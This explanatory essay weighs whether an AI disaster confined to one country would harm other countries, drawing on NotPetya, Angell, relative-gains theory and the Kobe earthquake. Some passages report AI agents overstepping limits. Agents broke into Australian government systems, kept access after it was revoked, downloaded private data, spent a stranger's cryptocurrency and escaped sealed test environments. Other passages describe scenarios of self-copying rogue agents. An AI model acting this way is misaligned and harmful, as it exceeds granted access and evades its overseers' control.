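# How an AI disaster confined to one country would affect the rest of the world

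## What it means for an AI disaster to stay in one country

An AI disaster confined to one country is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence system escapes human control and does most of its direct damage inside that country. The United States and China are the likeliest places for it, because companies there train the most capable systems. Other countries could still suffer, for example if chips stopped arriving, stock markets fell, or two nuclear powers misread each other's moves, but people disagree about how much. Some argue that economies depend on each other so heavily that every country would share the loss. Others expect the country where the disaster happens to bear nearly all of it, and think that its great-power rival in AI might come out ahead.

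If an AI disaster in the United States would badly hurt China, the Chinese government has its own reasons to care about safety practices in California, and the same is true in reverse. Other countries need to know whether they should prepare for a disaster they can neither cause nor prevent.

No such disaster has happened, so every estimate of its size is inferred from economic models or from other events, such as cyberattacks, earthquakes and bank failures.

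### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Official documents define the term differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment by a large group of experts, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A chatbot that cheats on a test could meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

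Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clear up the confusion over loss of control by looking at what people describe when they write about it. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the damage in dollars. They used that estimate as a proxy for both severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from the result they defined three degrees of loss of control.

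A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They set the upper limit at about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the $1 billion at which a 2011 American government risk assessment counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

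Bounded loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, with difficulty and at a high price. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are of this kind, and the least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion. The other four scenarios involve strict loss of control, which is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

The question of which other countries would lose arises only for bounded loss of control. A deviation below $1.4 billion is about 0.005% of annual US output, too little to move another country's economy. Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control could start in one country and still affect every country in absolute terms, so each government has a self-interest in other governments' caution, regardless of trade between them.

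A "bounded" disaster is limited in size, but not necessarily to one country. Stix and colleagues write that most bounded events would be containable or "at least geographically constrained", but their example is an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other, which takes at least two countries. The eight bounded scenarios vary widely in how easily they could be confined to one country. Two involve attacks on critical infrastructure, and power grids mostly end at the border. Two involve engineered pandemics, which would be very hard to contain. The other four are a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

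Another weakness of the scale is that it combines severity and persistence in one dollar figure, so a short, violent disaster looks the same as a slow one with the same total cost. The difference could matter a lot to other countries, since a slow disaster gives them time to find new suppliers. The literature also assumes by default that the disaster happens in the United States, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, so a Chinese disaster has received much less attention.

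### When the system itself crosses the border

Harm can reach another country in two ways. In direct spread, the AI system itself acts abroad, for instance by breaking into foreign networks. In spillover, the system doesn't act abroad but the consequences of the disaster are felt there, as when a factory at home stops and a customer overseas runs out of parts. Legal writing often treats the two together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), for example, counts as cross-border any AI harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. This makes sense for legal purposes, since victims need compensation either way. But the two must be distinguished when asking whether a disaster that stays in one country would hurt others, because confinement rules out only direct spread.

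The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 involved both, and its figures allow us to separate them roughly. It did not involve AI. Russian military intelligence released the malware on 27 June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. The attackers planted it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for their tax reports (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). From there it spread between machines without human help. It exploited a flaw in computers that lacked a recent update, took administrators' passwords from their memory, and used those passwords to enter machines that did have the update. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

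Crosignani and colleagues found sufficient data on eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the malware hit directly. The reported costs run from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, which could not deliver vaccines to the American public health authorities. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Together the eight lost about $1.8 billion, all through direct spread.

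Companies that bought from those eight firms lost a further $7.3 billion because their supplier had stopped working. That is four times the direct losses, and the economists call it a conservative estimate. They calculated it by combining company accounts with a database of almost a million relationships between customers and suppliers. Neither the suppliers of the eight firms nor the customers of their customers showed significant losses, so the shock spread one step down the supply chain and then faded.

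By another count, NotPetya mostly affected Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, while the White House described billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. It is unclear what the 80 percent measures, though it may be a share of infected machines. If it refers to direct damage in dollars, and the eight foreign firms' $1.8 billion was roughly the remaining fifth, then Ukraine's direct loss was about $7 billion. The foreign firms' customers also lost about $7 billion, without being infected themselves. This comparison is crude, since the eight listed companies were certainly not the only victims abroad, but it suggests how an event can look confined on one measure and shared on another.

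NotPetya is still an imperfect guide to a confined disaster. The $7.3 billion resulted from infections that had already spread beyond Ukraine, and with perfect containment neither sum would have arisen. The ratio between them can still be applied, with some caution, because a customer whose supplier stops operating is in the same position whether the fault is in the supplier's foreign subsidiary or at its head office.

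The AI cases of 2026 are much smaller, but they bear on whether a disaster can stay in one country. They involve agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In June 2026 an experimental agent at the American company OpenAI was looking for public figures on spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, when the normal route failed, the agent found a vulnerability in the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and used it to open internal files. It saw no individual patient records. OpenAI told the Australian agency in charge on 10 September, some weeks after noticing the breach.

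OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's own email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. By 26 September, it had also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

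These warnings came out of a broad review that OpenAI was conducting after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A Harvard economist's column in Business Standard explains that researchers had switched off many of the safeguards on two models to test their hacking skills inside a sealed environment, and the models used an unknown flaw in third-party software to get out. In September, Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reported the first cases that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework.

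The list has grown since. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of them from May or June and most found or published months later. In one, an agent asked to find public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, kept its access after the changes were undone, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

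On Apollo's scale, all of this looks like deviation, since the disclosures describe copied data and a small unauthorised payment, far less than $1.4 billion in damage. But nobody had aimed the Medicare agent at a foreign government. It ended up in an Australian system because the question was about Victoria, and the border made no difference. The delay matters too, because a developer that needs weeks or months to learn where its agents have been cannot promise that a more dangerous one would stay in the country.

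Confinement is therefore an assumption, and in some scenarios an optimistic one. It is most plausible when the damage is physical and local, or when operators cut the system off from foreign networks early. Assuming confinement isolates the harm from spillover, which is the minimum harm to other countries, since direct spread could only add to it. If spillover turns out to be small, that is reassuring only as long as the system stays inside the border. The Harvard economist warns of "hazards that no country can contain", and he may be right, but he is warning about systems that get out. His warning gives no reason to think that a contained disaster would also harm other countries.

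### How the consequences travel

Spillover has four main channels:

- Supply: the country of origin stops producing or shipping goods and services that others need, such as chip designs, and they cannot replace them quickly.
- Finance: investors sell, lenders pull back, and losses spread through asset prices and credit to countries that bought nothing from the damaged firms.
- Trade: households and companies in the country of origin buy less from abroad, and its government may close ports, suspend online services or restrict exports.
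- Military instability: a government in crisis, or one watching a crisis in a rival, mistakes an accident for an attack or a precaution for a threat.

Tran's examples of cross-border AI harm involve several of these channels. They include financial market crises, attacks on critical infrastructure, and military systems that escalate a conflict on their own. The NotPetya cyberattack provides evidence mainly on the first channel and a little on the second. The share prices of directly affected firms fell by about 5 percent after the firms disclosed the damage, and their customers drew on bank credit lines, at higher interest margins, to cover the shortfall.

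How much a channel matters depends on whether countries have had time to adjust. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how strongly a change in one country harms another before the second has had time to alter its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. If two countries each import a third of their oil, a price rise hurts both equally at first, so they are equally sensitive. If one can turn to its own wells at moderate expense and the other has none, the second is far more vulnerable.

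The NotPetya data show the same split among companies. Customers of the firms hit by the attack were sensitive, since their profits fell. Most of the loss fell on customers that had few other suppliers in the same industry or that bought specialised inputs. As a group, the affected customers maintained investment and employment by spending cash reserves and borrowing. Afterwards they were more likely to take on new suppliers and to drop the ones whose service had been disrupted. Switching suppliers limits the harm to the customer but makes it worse for the original supplier, which may not get the business back. Similarly, adjustment abroad after a national disaster could deepen the loss in the country of origin and shift some of its markets to a competitor.

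Evidence from the first days of a shock, such as a stock market fall, mostly shows sensitivity. A claim that other countries would suffer for years needs evidence of vulnerability, which is usually harder to find.

### Three tests of a shared loss

People who call an AI disaster everyone's loss can mean at least three things, and the evidence may support one without the others.

The weakest test of whether a disaster has spread to another country is whether that country loses anything at all. Almost any large disaster in a big economy would meet this test, because trade and finance would carry some of the losses abroad.

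The second test is whether the other country loses a comparable share of its income. This depends as much on the country's size as on the strength of the link. In an invented example, a country of origin with an income of $30 trillion loses a tenth of it, or $3 trillion. The pass-through, the fraction of that loss that reappears in another country, is 2 percent, or $60 billion. For a rival with an income of $20 trillion, this is 0.3 percent of income, a mild slowdown. For a third country with an income of $1 trillion, it is 6 percent, a deep recession and not far from the proportional loss in the country of origin. A small, open economy can therefore share a disaster that barely affects a great power. The example applies the same pass-through to both countries, but real pass-through will differ from country to country.

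The third test applies mainly to the rival, and it is whether the rival ends up worse off even after counting any gain in its position. Such a relative gain can exist even when both countries are poorer. Let *l* be the share of income that the rival loses, in percentage points, and *g* the number of points by which the country of origin loses more. Let *w* be the number of points of its own income that the rival's government would give up for each point of relative gain. The rival is worse off overall if

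*l* > *w* × *g*.

In the example *l* is 0.3 and *g* is 9.7, so the rival regards the disaster as a loss only if *w* is below about 0.03, meaning it is nearly indifferent to its rank. If the pass-through were ten times as strong, *l* would be 3 and *g* would be 7, and the disaster would be a loss for any government with *w* below about 0.43. Economists can estimate *l* and *g*, with wide margins of error, but not *w*, which depends on what a government wants and how much it fears the other side. The value of *w* could even be negative, because a government that expects a weakened nuclear power to behave dangerously may see the other's collapse as harmful to itself.

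## The case that every country would share the loss

The idea that one great power's ruin would also damage its rival is more than a century old. Norman Angell, a British journalist, made it famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910), when Britain and Germany were competing for trade and building battleships against each other. A leading English newspaper had claimed that if Germany disappeared, every Englishman would be richer within two days. Angell thought credit and trade had made this impossible.

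### Angell on credit and trade

In *The Impossibility of Confiscation*, a chapter of the book, Angell asked what would happen if a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England. All other British banks relied on it, so their depositors would rush to withdraw money and every bank would stop paying. London also settled payments for merchants around the world, so foreigners who held bills payable there would find them worthless. Lenders elsewhere would raise interest rates, and share prices would fall. German firms would lose many times what the gold was worth.

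Part of this harm comes from the theft, because investors would avoid a country that robs banks. An AI accident in the United States would give investors no such reason to avoid China. Angell's other example, the American banking panic of 1907, is closer to a confined disaster, since it began inside one country and no foreign government caused it. The panic pushed the Bank of England's interest rate up to 7 percent, which in Angell's view ruined many British businesses that would otherwise have survived. London drew gold from seventeen other countries to supply New York, and banks in Berlin gave up some of theirs to protect themselves. Angell quotes a French commentator who thought the United States and Germany had the worst of the crisis, and that their competitors England and France "suffered only less than the countries directly affected". Neither he nor Angell gives figures for the difference.

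In the next chapter, *Foreign Trade and Military Power*, Angell considers what would happen if the rival vanished. Germans owed British lenders a lot of money, he points out, so Germany's destruction would cause a panic in London. British industry would be in no condition to take over Germany's customers in other countries, and Britain would lose a market as large as Canada and South Africa combined. A country pays for its imports by selling exports, so destroying it as a competitor largely destroys it as a customer too.

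This argument is strongest when two countries sell each other a lot and the panic lasts. If the rival recovers within months while the country where the disaster happened is still in ruins, the rival could take over markets in third countries.

### What 1914 did and did not refute

The First World War broke out four years after the book appeared. A reviewer of a later edition recalled in The Spectator's *Prophecies of Norman Angell* (1933) that bank balances did not vanish, and that Britain fought for more than four years while seeming as prosperous as ever. Angell's critics declared him discredited.

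Angell had never said that war was impossible, only that nobody could profit from it, and he had already insisted on this distinction in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912). The war did little to refute his argument, and by 1933 The Spectator's reviewer thought it so obviously true that younger readers might wonder why anyone had questioned it. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, argued that a conqueror could make some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the cost of the war.

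The war did count against other parts of the argument. The almost immediate financial collapse that Angell described did not come. He had expected financiers to force their government to stop before the damage became ruinous, and they did not. Governments can accept an enormous shared loss when they think enough is at stake, so the prospect of one would not by itself make them careful with AI. Angell had also claimed in 1910 that no conqueror could greatly damage another country's trade for long. In the later edition he wrote instead that an invader could do so, but only by greatly harming itself. The Spectator's reviewer called the original claim an overstatement.

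The war is weak evidence for or against the idea that a disaster confined to one country would hurt the rest. Britain and Germany were both fighting, so it is hard to separate what each lost because the other was harmed from what it spent on the war.

### The claim that a rogue AI would reach every country

Writers on AI often don't distinguish the claim that a rogue AI would itself spread abroad from the claim that a disaster confined to one country would still affect others. For example, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argue that contact between the United States and China lowers the risk of AI catastrophes that "could spill across borders", a phrase that fits either claim.

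Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They write that a state that loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states", and they describe three ways in which this could happen:

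- People come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer afford to switch it off.
- Someone deliberately releases a dangerous agent.
- AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone can supervise.

They illustrate the third with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They expect that anyone who tried this at full speed would probably lose control.

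In the most dangerous of these scenarios, the AI itself harms other countries. A released agent copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money to fund its projects, and finally uses hijacked robots to spread bioweapons. The paper also includes a diagram of what might follow an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Every branch in which control of the AI fails ends in the death of all humanity.

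On Apollo's scale, this is strict loss of control. The proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects rests partly on this danger. But we can't infer from it how much a bounded disaster in California would hurt China.

Several calls for cooperation in 2026 rest on the idea that every country would share the loss from an AI disaster. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, hopes in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" will bring the two governments together. He is referring to threats to all of humanity, such as extinction. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, an editorial writer at The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that "no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence".

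Other calls don't depend on either claim. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and says such risks do not depend on which country's company made the model. This is a good reason to exchange safety methods, but it shows only that the US and China face the same kind of danger at home, not that a disaster in one would harm the other.

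Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, similarly says in The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* that Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI "poses risks to both countries".

### The claim that the consequences would travel

The clearest recent statement of the second claim is Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney. They argue that the United States has an interest in cooperating with China even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own AI development, because both powers gain if someone contains AI-enabled cyber incidents "before they cascade through third countries, shared software infrastructure and global supply chains". Harm that cascades through supply chains is spillover, though harm that cascades through shared software might be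 direct spread. To support their view that agents are becoming harder to contain, Zhang and Du cite the OpenAI incidents, which are evidence about systems that get out.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, fears that AI in the armed forces could start a conflict by accident and that automated trading could crash the markets. He treats misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a separate and more distant threat. He does not explain how a disaster in one country would set off the conflict or the crash.

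A disaster in one country could also hurt others by reducing confidence in AI. Daniel Castro, who works at an American technology think tank, compares AI safety with reactor safety, on which American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War. In his China Daily article *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), he writes that neither China nor the United States benefits if accidents "undermine confidence in the technology itself". If an American disaster frightened people away from AI everywhere, Chinese developers would lose customers without any failure of their own. But if it frightened people away only from American AI, Chinese developers could gain those customers.

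Tran makes the fullest argument, which is that even well-governed states "remain indirectly exposed" through data flows, shared infrastructure and supply chains. Companies in many countries build products on the same foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that others adapt. In one of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. A fault in the original model can pass into the products built on it, however careful the local regulator is. The data, computing power and engineering behind a model also come from several countries, so a failure in one country can affect the others.

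The supply chain here is the one that produces AI systems, not trade in general. A faulty model that gives bad medical advice abroad is also closer to direct spread than to spillover. However, the same dependence could transmit the effects of a confined disaster. If the American government ordered a developer to withdraw its model, foreign products that run on the developer's servers would stop working, even though the model had done no harm outside the United States. Tran does not make this argument or estimate how exposed any country is, and even concedes that a slow government response to an AI incident may be less catastrophic than a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crisis.

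Victims abroad would probably have to bear most of their own losses. Tran uses nuclear accident law as one model for compensation, because it makes a reactor's operator liable even if nobody proves fault. The 1960 Paris Convention on nuclear accidents combines private, national and international cover worth at least €1.5 billion, but the cheapest of Apollo's bounded scenarios would cost about $30 billion. Tran also doubts that the United States and China would easily agree on a similar scheme for AI.

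Four of these works, by Zhang and Du, Sullivan, Castro, and Tran, make the second claim. The first three mainly assert it, while Tran argues for it at length but without measurements.

### The argument in four premises

Combining Angell's economics with the modern worries gives a stronger argument than any of these authors makes alone:

1. **The shock is large.** The disaster costs the country of origin a substantial part of its income. The two worked cases test this.
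2. **The links are strong.** Much of the loss reappears abroad through supply, finance, trade or military conflict. The sections on chips, financial markets, lost demand and war each test one of these links.
3. **Substitutes are scarce.** Other countries cannot quickly replace what the country of origin supplied or bought. The sections on chips and on separating the American and Chinese economies test this.
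4. **No gain offsets the loss.** What other countries gain, for instance by taking over markets, is worth less to them than what they lose. The case for a gain to the rival, which comes next, tests this.

If all four hold, every country loses. Leaving war aside, simple arithmetic shows how much work each premise does. Let *S* be the loss in the country of origin and *p* the fraction that would reappear in another country if nobody adjusted. Let *a* be the fraction of this harm that the other country avoids by finding substitutes, *B* the income it gains from the disaster, and *Y* its total income. Its net loss, as a percentage of its income, is

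*l* = 100 × (*S* × *p* × (1 − *a*) − *B*) / *Y*.

The 2 percent pass-through in the earlier invented example could mean that 5 percent of the $3 trillion loss, or $150 billion, first reached the other country, which then avoided 60 percent of it by finding substitutes. The remaining loss would be the same $60 billion.

The first three premises multiply, so if any one of them fails badly, little harm is left. Even a very large shock does little harm abroad if the links are weak or substitutes are easy to find. The fourth premise matters most for the rival. An extra $60 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of its income, would cancel its loss, and a large exporter might plausibly gain that much from a competitor's collapse. The third country would need a gain worth 6 percent of its income, which is far less likely. These figures leave out any value the rival's government puts on its relative gain.

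The first premise doesn't follow just from calling a disaster bounded. A $30 billion loss would be about 0.1 percent of American output. With the same 2 percent pass-through, $600 million would reach the other country, too little for any great power to notice.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect larger losses in the future. As companies and public services hand more work to AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive, much like cutting the power supply. Regaining control could then do more damage than the AI had done. This would also strengthen the second premise, because foreign customers would lose the same services.

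The NotPetya figures support the second premise, since customers lost about four times as much as the infected firms. They give less support to the third, because many customers found new suppliers and the damage faded after one step in the supply chain.

AI services show the same tension, even when they flow from China to the United States. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese open models now account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Many American firms would therefore notice a Chinese disaster. But anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it after its maker has collapsed, and a service that offers many models makes it easier to switch.

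War doesn't fit the formula, because the damage it does need not be proportional to the original loss. If one nuclear power mistook a modest accident for an attack by another, the resulting war could hurt both far more than the accident did, and neither could replace what it lost by finding a new supplier. The argument for a shared loss could therefore hold even if the economic links were weak, provided the accident made war much more likely.

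## The case that the loss would stay at home and a rival could gain

People who expect the loss to stay at home accept that countries trade with and lend to one another. They think that little of the damage would reach other countries, that those countries would soon find substitutes, and that some would pick up business the country of origin had lost. In the earlier formula, this means *p* is small, *a* is close to 1 and *B* is large.

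The rival could gain the most because it already competes in AI with the country where the disaster happened. If the American government switched off its most advanced systems after a disaster, Chinese developers could catch up even at their current pace. Decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade and technology links between the two countries, would strengthen this case because the harm would have fewer ways to spread.

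### Accidents as a running cost

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) explains how a country that comes second in the race to advanced AI could gain from the leader's accidents. He starts from the work of Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents will happen in complex and tightly connected systems however good the safety devices are. Companies and governments are now putting AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal. Long-run success then depends on the net benefit, meaning the benefits of AI minus the losses from its accidents, added up over the years.

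He imagines four futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, and only the accidents differ:

| Scenario | Worldwide result | How far the damage travels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits far exceed costs | Mostly stays within one firm; little or nothing crosses borders |
| 2 | Benefits slightly exceed costs | May reach firms and countries beyond the first adopters |
| 3 | Costs slightly exceed benefits | Spreads through whole industries and countries, possibly several countries at once |
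| 4 | Costs far exceed benefits | Countries suffer again and again from accidents that others caused |

Jackson then compares a leader with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later. The runner-up has the same yearly benefits but 5 percent lower accident costs, because it manages risk a little better. In Scenario 2 the leader stays ahead for a while, and then the runner-up overtakes it. In Scenario 3 the leader falls further into loss every year while the runner-up makes a tiny gain.

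Jackson draws these paths as curves without numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *c* the leader's yearly accident cost and *T* the head start in years. After *t* years the leader has accumulated (*b* − *c*) × *t*, and the runner-up (*b* − 0.95*c*) × (*t* − *T*). The runner-up is ahead once

*t* > *T* × (*b* − 0.95*c*) / (0.05*c*).

Suppose that *b* is 100, *c* is 90 and the head start is two years. The leader nets 10 a year and the runner-up, whose accidents cost 5 percent less, nets 14.5. The runner-up takes the lead about six and a half years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only 50 a year, this takes 42 years. If they cost 110, both countries lose money every year, but the runner-up loses less. A small advantage in safety therefore changes the outcome quickly only when accidents cost nearly as much as the benefits are worth, or slightly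 more.

Jackson's comparison involves a steady stream of accidents, but with a small change it also applies to a confined disaster, which is one big loss. If both countries net 10 a year, a two-year head start is worth 20. A single disaster that sets the leader back by more than 20 therefore puts the runner-up ahead, provided the runner-up loses nothing.

Jackson makes a similar proviso, writing that "the winner's disaster could quickly become the runner(s)-up's advantage" if the costs are local to the winner, or if the others' own precautions protect them. In the example with yearly costs, the runner-up would lose its whole advantage if just 5 percent of the leader's accident costs also fell on it, leaving aside any harm that flows the other way. With a single large disaster, the runner-up could bear a larger share of the costs and still come out ahead of the leader. Suppose the disaster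 costs the leader 60 and half of that, 30, also reaches the runner-up. The runner-up still ends up 10 ahead of the leader, but it is 30 poorer than if nothing had happened.

The scenarios that would hurt the leader most support the opposite view. In Scenarios 3 and 4, Jackson thinks accidents would almost certainly cross borders. Countries that hardly use AI would fare worst, since they would suffer from other countries' accidents without benefiting from AI, and he warns that the leaders "might take everyone else down with them". Some of this harm would spread directly, which can't happen if the disaster is confined to one country. The rest would travel through supply chains and infrastructure, and Jackson doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

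He gives two further reasons why latecomers might do well. They avoid the debts of the race, which already costs American investors hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Learning takes time, though, and a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint (2026) suggests that Chinese systems may be only months behind American ones. The columnist also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the sealed environment where testers were examining its hacking skills. A rival only months behind could have its own disaster before it had learned from the first.

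### Why a state might accept a loss

A runner-up that is poorer but ahead has made a relative gain, and political scientists have long argued about how much states care for such gains. Joseph Grieco set out the realist position in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Realists hold that states have no world government to protect them, so each must worry about what others could do with greater power. Grieco expressed this as

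*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*),

where *U* is how well a state thinks it has done, *V* is its own payoff, *W* is the other state's payoff, and *k* is how much the gap between them matters to it. This is the earlier test for the rival, with *k* in the place of *w*. With the losses from that example, 0.3 percent of income for the rival and 10 percent for the country of origin, a *k* of 0.1 makes the rival's *U* about +0.7, so its government regards the disaster as a gain.

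Grieco thought that *k* was always above zero and larger between adversaries than between allies. That is plausible for two nuclear powers, since either might see the other's crisis as a chance to press a military advantage. But he was explaining why states turn down agreements that would benefit both sides. It would fit his theory if a government withheld safety research from its rival or was slow to send help after a disaster, but it is a much bigger step to say that the government would welcome the disaster.

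Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that such concerns obstruct cooperation when there are only two states. They can turn an ordinary bargain into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. But he argued that the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows.

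A hypothetical extension of the example shows one reason. Suppose the rival compares itself equally with five countries, and four of them lose the same 0.3 percent that it does. Its average gain in position falls from 9.7 points to about 1.9, so it regards the disaster as a gain only if *k* is above 0.15, up from 0.03. If some of the other four lost less than the rival, it would lose ground to them, and *k* would have to be higher still.

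Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. In the exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Snidal offered another proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. For AI, the strength of Snidal's point depends on which competition a government has in mind. It is strong in trade, where dozens of countries compete. But there are really only two great powers at the frontier of AI, and Snidal and Grieco agree about the two-power case.

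### Kobe's lost cargo

There is good evidence that a competitor can keep what it gains from someone else's disaster. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake wrecked the port of Kobe in Japan, one of the world's ten busiest container ports. The Los Angeles Times' *Closure of Port of Kobe Will Disrupt Shipping Worldwide* (1995) predicted at least six months of closure. Within ten days, companies were sending goods in small boats to Busan in South Korea to be loaded onto large container ships. Busan had been using about 65 percent of its capacity before the earthquake, and a second Los Angeles Times report (1995) described it as booked up afterward.

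Xu and Itoh (2017) found in *Density economies and transport geography* that Kobe's traffic fell by 1.4 million standard containers from 1994 to 1995, while Busan's rose by 1.3 million. Traffic at the other big ports nearby barely changed, so most of the cargo apparently went to one foreign competitor.

Much of the container traffic that left Kobe after the earthquake stayed at other ports. Eight months after the earthquake, a manager at a leading Kobe cargo handler said that the port could again handle all its former tonnage, but only 63 percent of the container business had come back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Quake Recovery of Kobe's Port in Doubt*. By 2014 traffic had settled at about 80 percent of the old level. Containers changing ships on their way to another country fell from 31.6 percent of Kobe's traffic in 1994 to less than 1 percent in 2011. At Busan, their share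 rose from 6 percent in 1992 to 45 percent in 2011.

Xu and Itoh explain this by economies of density. When more cargo passes through a port, shipping companies can use larger ships and run them more often, which lowers the cost per container and attracts still more cargo. To test this, they looked at northern Japan, which the earthquake did not damage and which had rarely used Kobe. Before 1995, more than 80 percent of its containers went through Tokyo and Yokohama. Afterwards, little changed in the areas near Tokyo, but in more distant areas the two ports' share fell to about 40 percent. Most of the rest left through small local ports and probably went on to Busan. The survey does not record foreign transfers directly, so Xu and Itoh inferred this because about 80 percent of the traffic of such ports is transferred at Busan.

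So two undamaged ports lost business because a third was damaged. Countries outside a disaster can therefore lose market share to whoever gains from it, even if the disaster itself costs them nothing.

But the earthquake seems to have sped up a change that had already begun. Ports in South Korea and China had been taking cargo from Japan since the late 1980s, and the South Korean government was paying for Busan to expand. Busan could take the cargo because about a third of its capacity was free. An AI developer would likewise need spare computing power to take over a ruined competitor's customers.

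duPont, Noy and colleagues (2015), in *The long-run socio-economic consequences of a large disaster*, compared 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards over three decades. They found that for more than fifteen years after the earthquake, average income in Kobe stayed below what it would otherwise have been. The surrounding areas suffered at first but then made some lasting gains. Neither they nor Xu and Itoh estimate whether South Korea as a whole became richer.

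### Bystanders in the trade war

The trade war between the United States and China in 2018 and 2019 gives a broader picture of what happens to other countries when the two largest economies hurt each other. The two governments put tariffs on about $450 billion of trade. In *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations*, Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) examined how this changed the exports of countries outside the dispute by comparing, for each country, products that the United States or China had taxed with products that neither had.

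On average, the bystanders' exports of the taxed products grew 6.4 percent more than their exports of the untaxed ones. They sold more of the taxed products to the United States and to the rest of the world, and about the same amount to China. If they had only been filling gaps in the American market, their sales elsewhere should have stayed level or fallen. Fajgelbaum and colleagues think that larger production runs lowered the bystanders' costs, which resembles what happened at Busan.

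Individual countries differed widely from the average. Relative exports rose by 14.6 percent in Thailand, 9.1 percent in Mexico and just 1.2 percent in Canada, and they fell by 11.3 percent in Ukraine. The margins of error are wide, and only Thailand's figure is clearly different from zero. Countries tended to gain if their goods could replace Chinese or American ones. Ukraine and Colombia mostly sold goods that buyers use together with Chinese or American products, so they lost sales when trade in those products shrank. The mix of goods a country exported before the trade war explained very little of the variation. About three quarters of it came from differences in how individual countries responded, so it would be hard to predict which countries would gain from an AI disaster.

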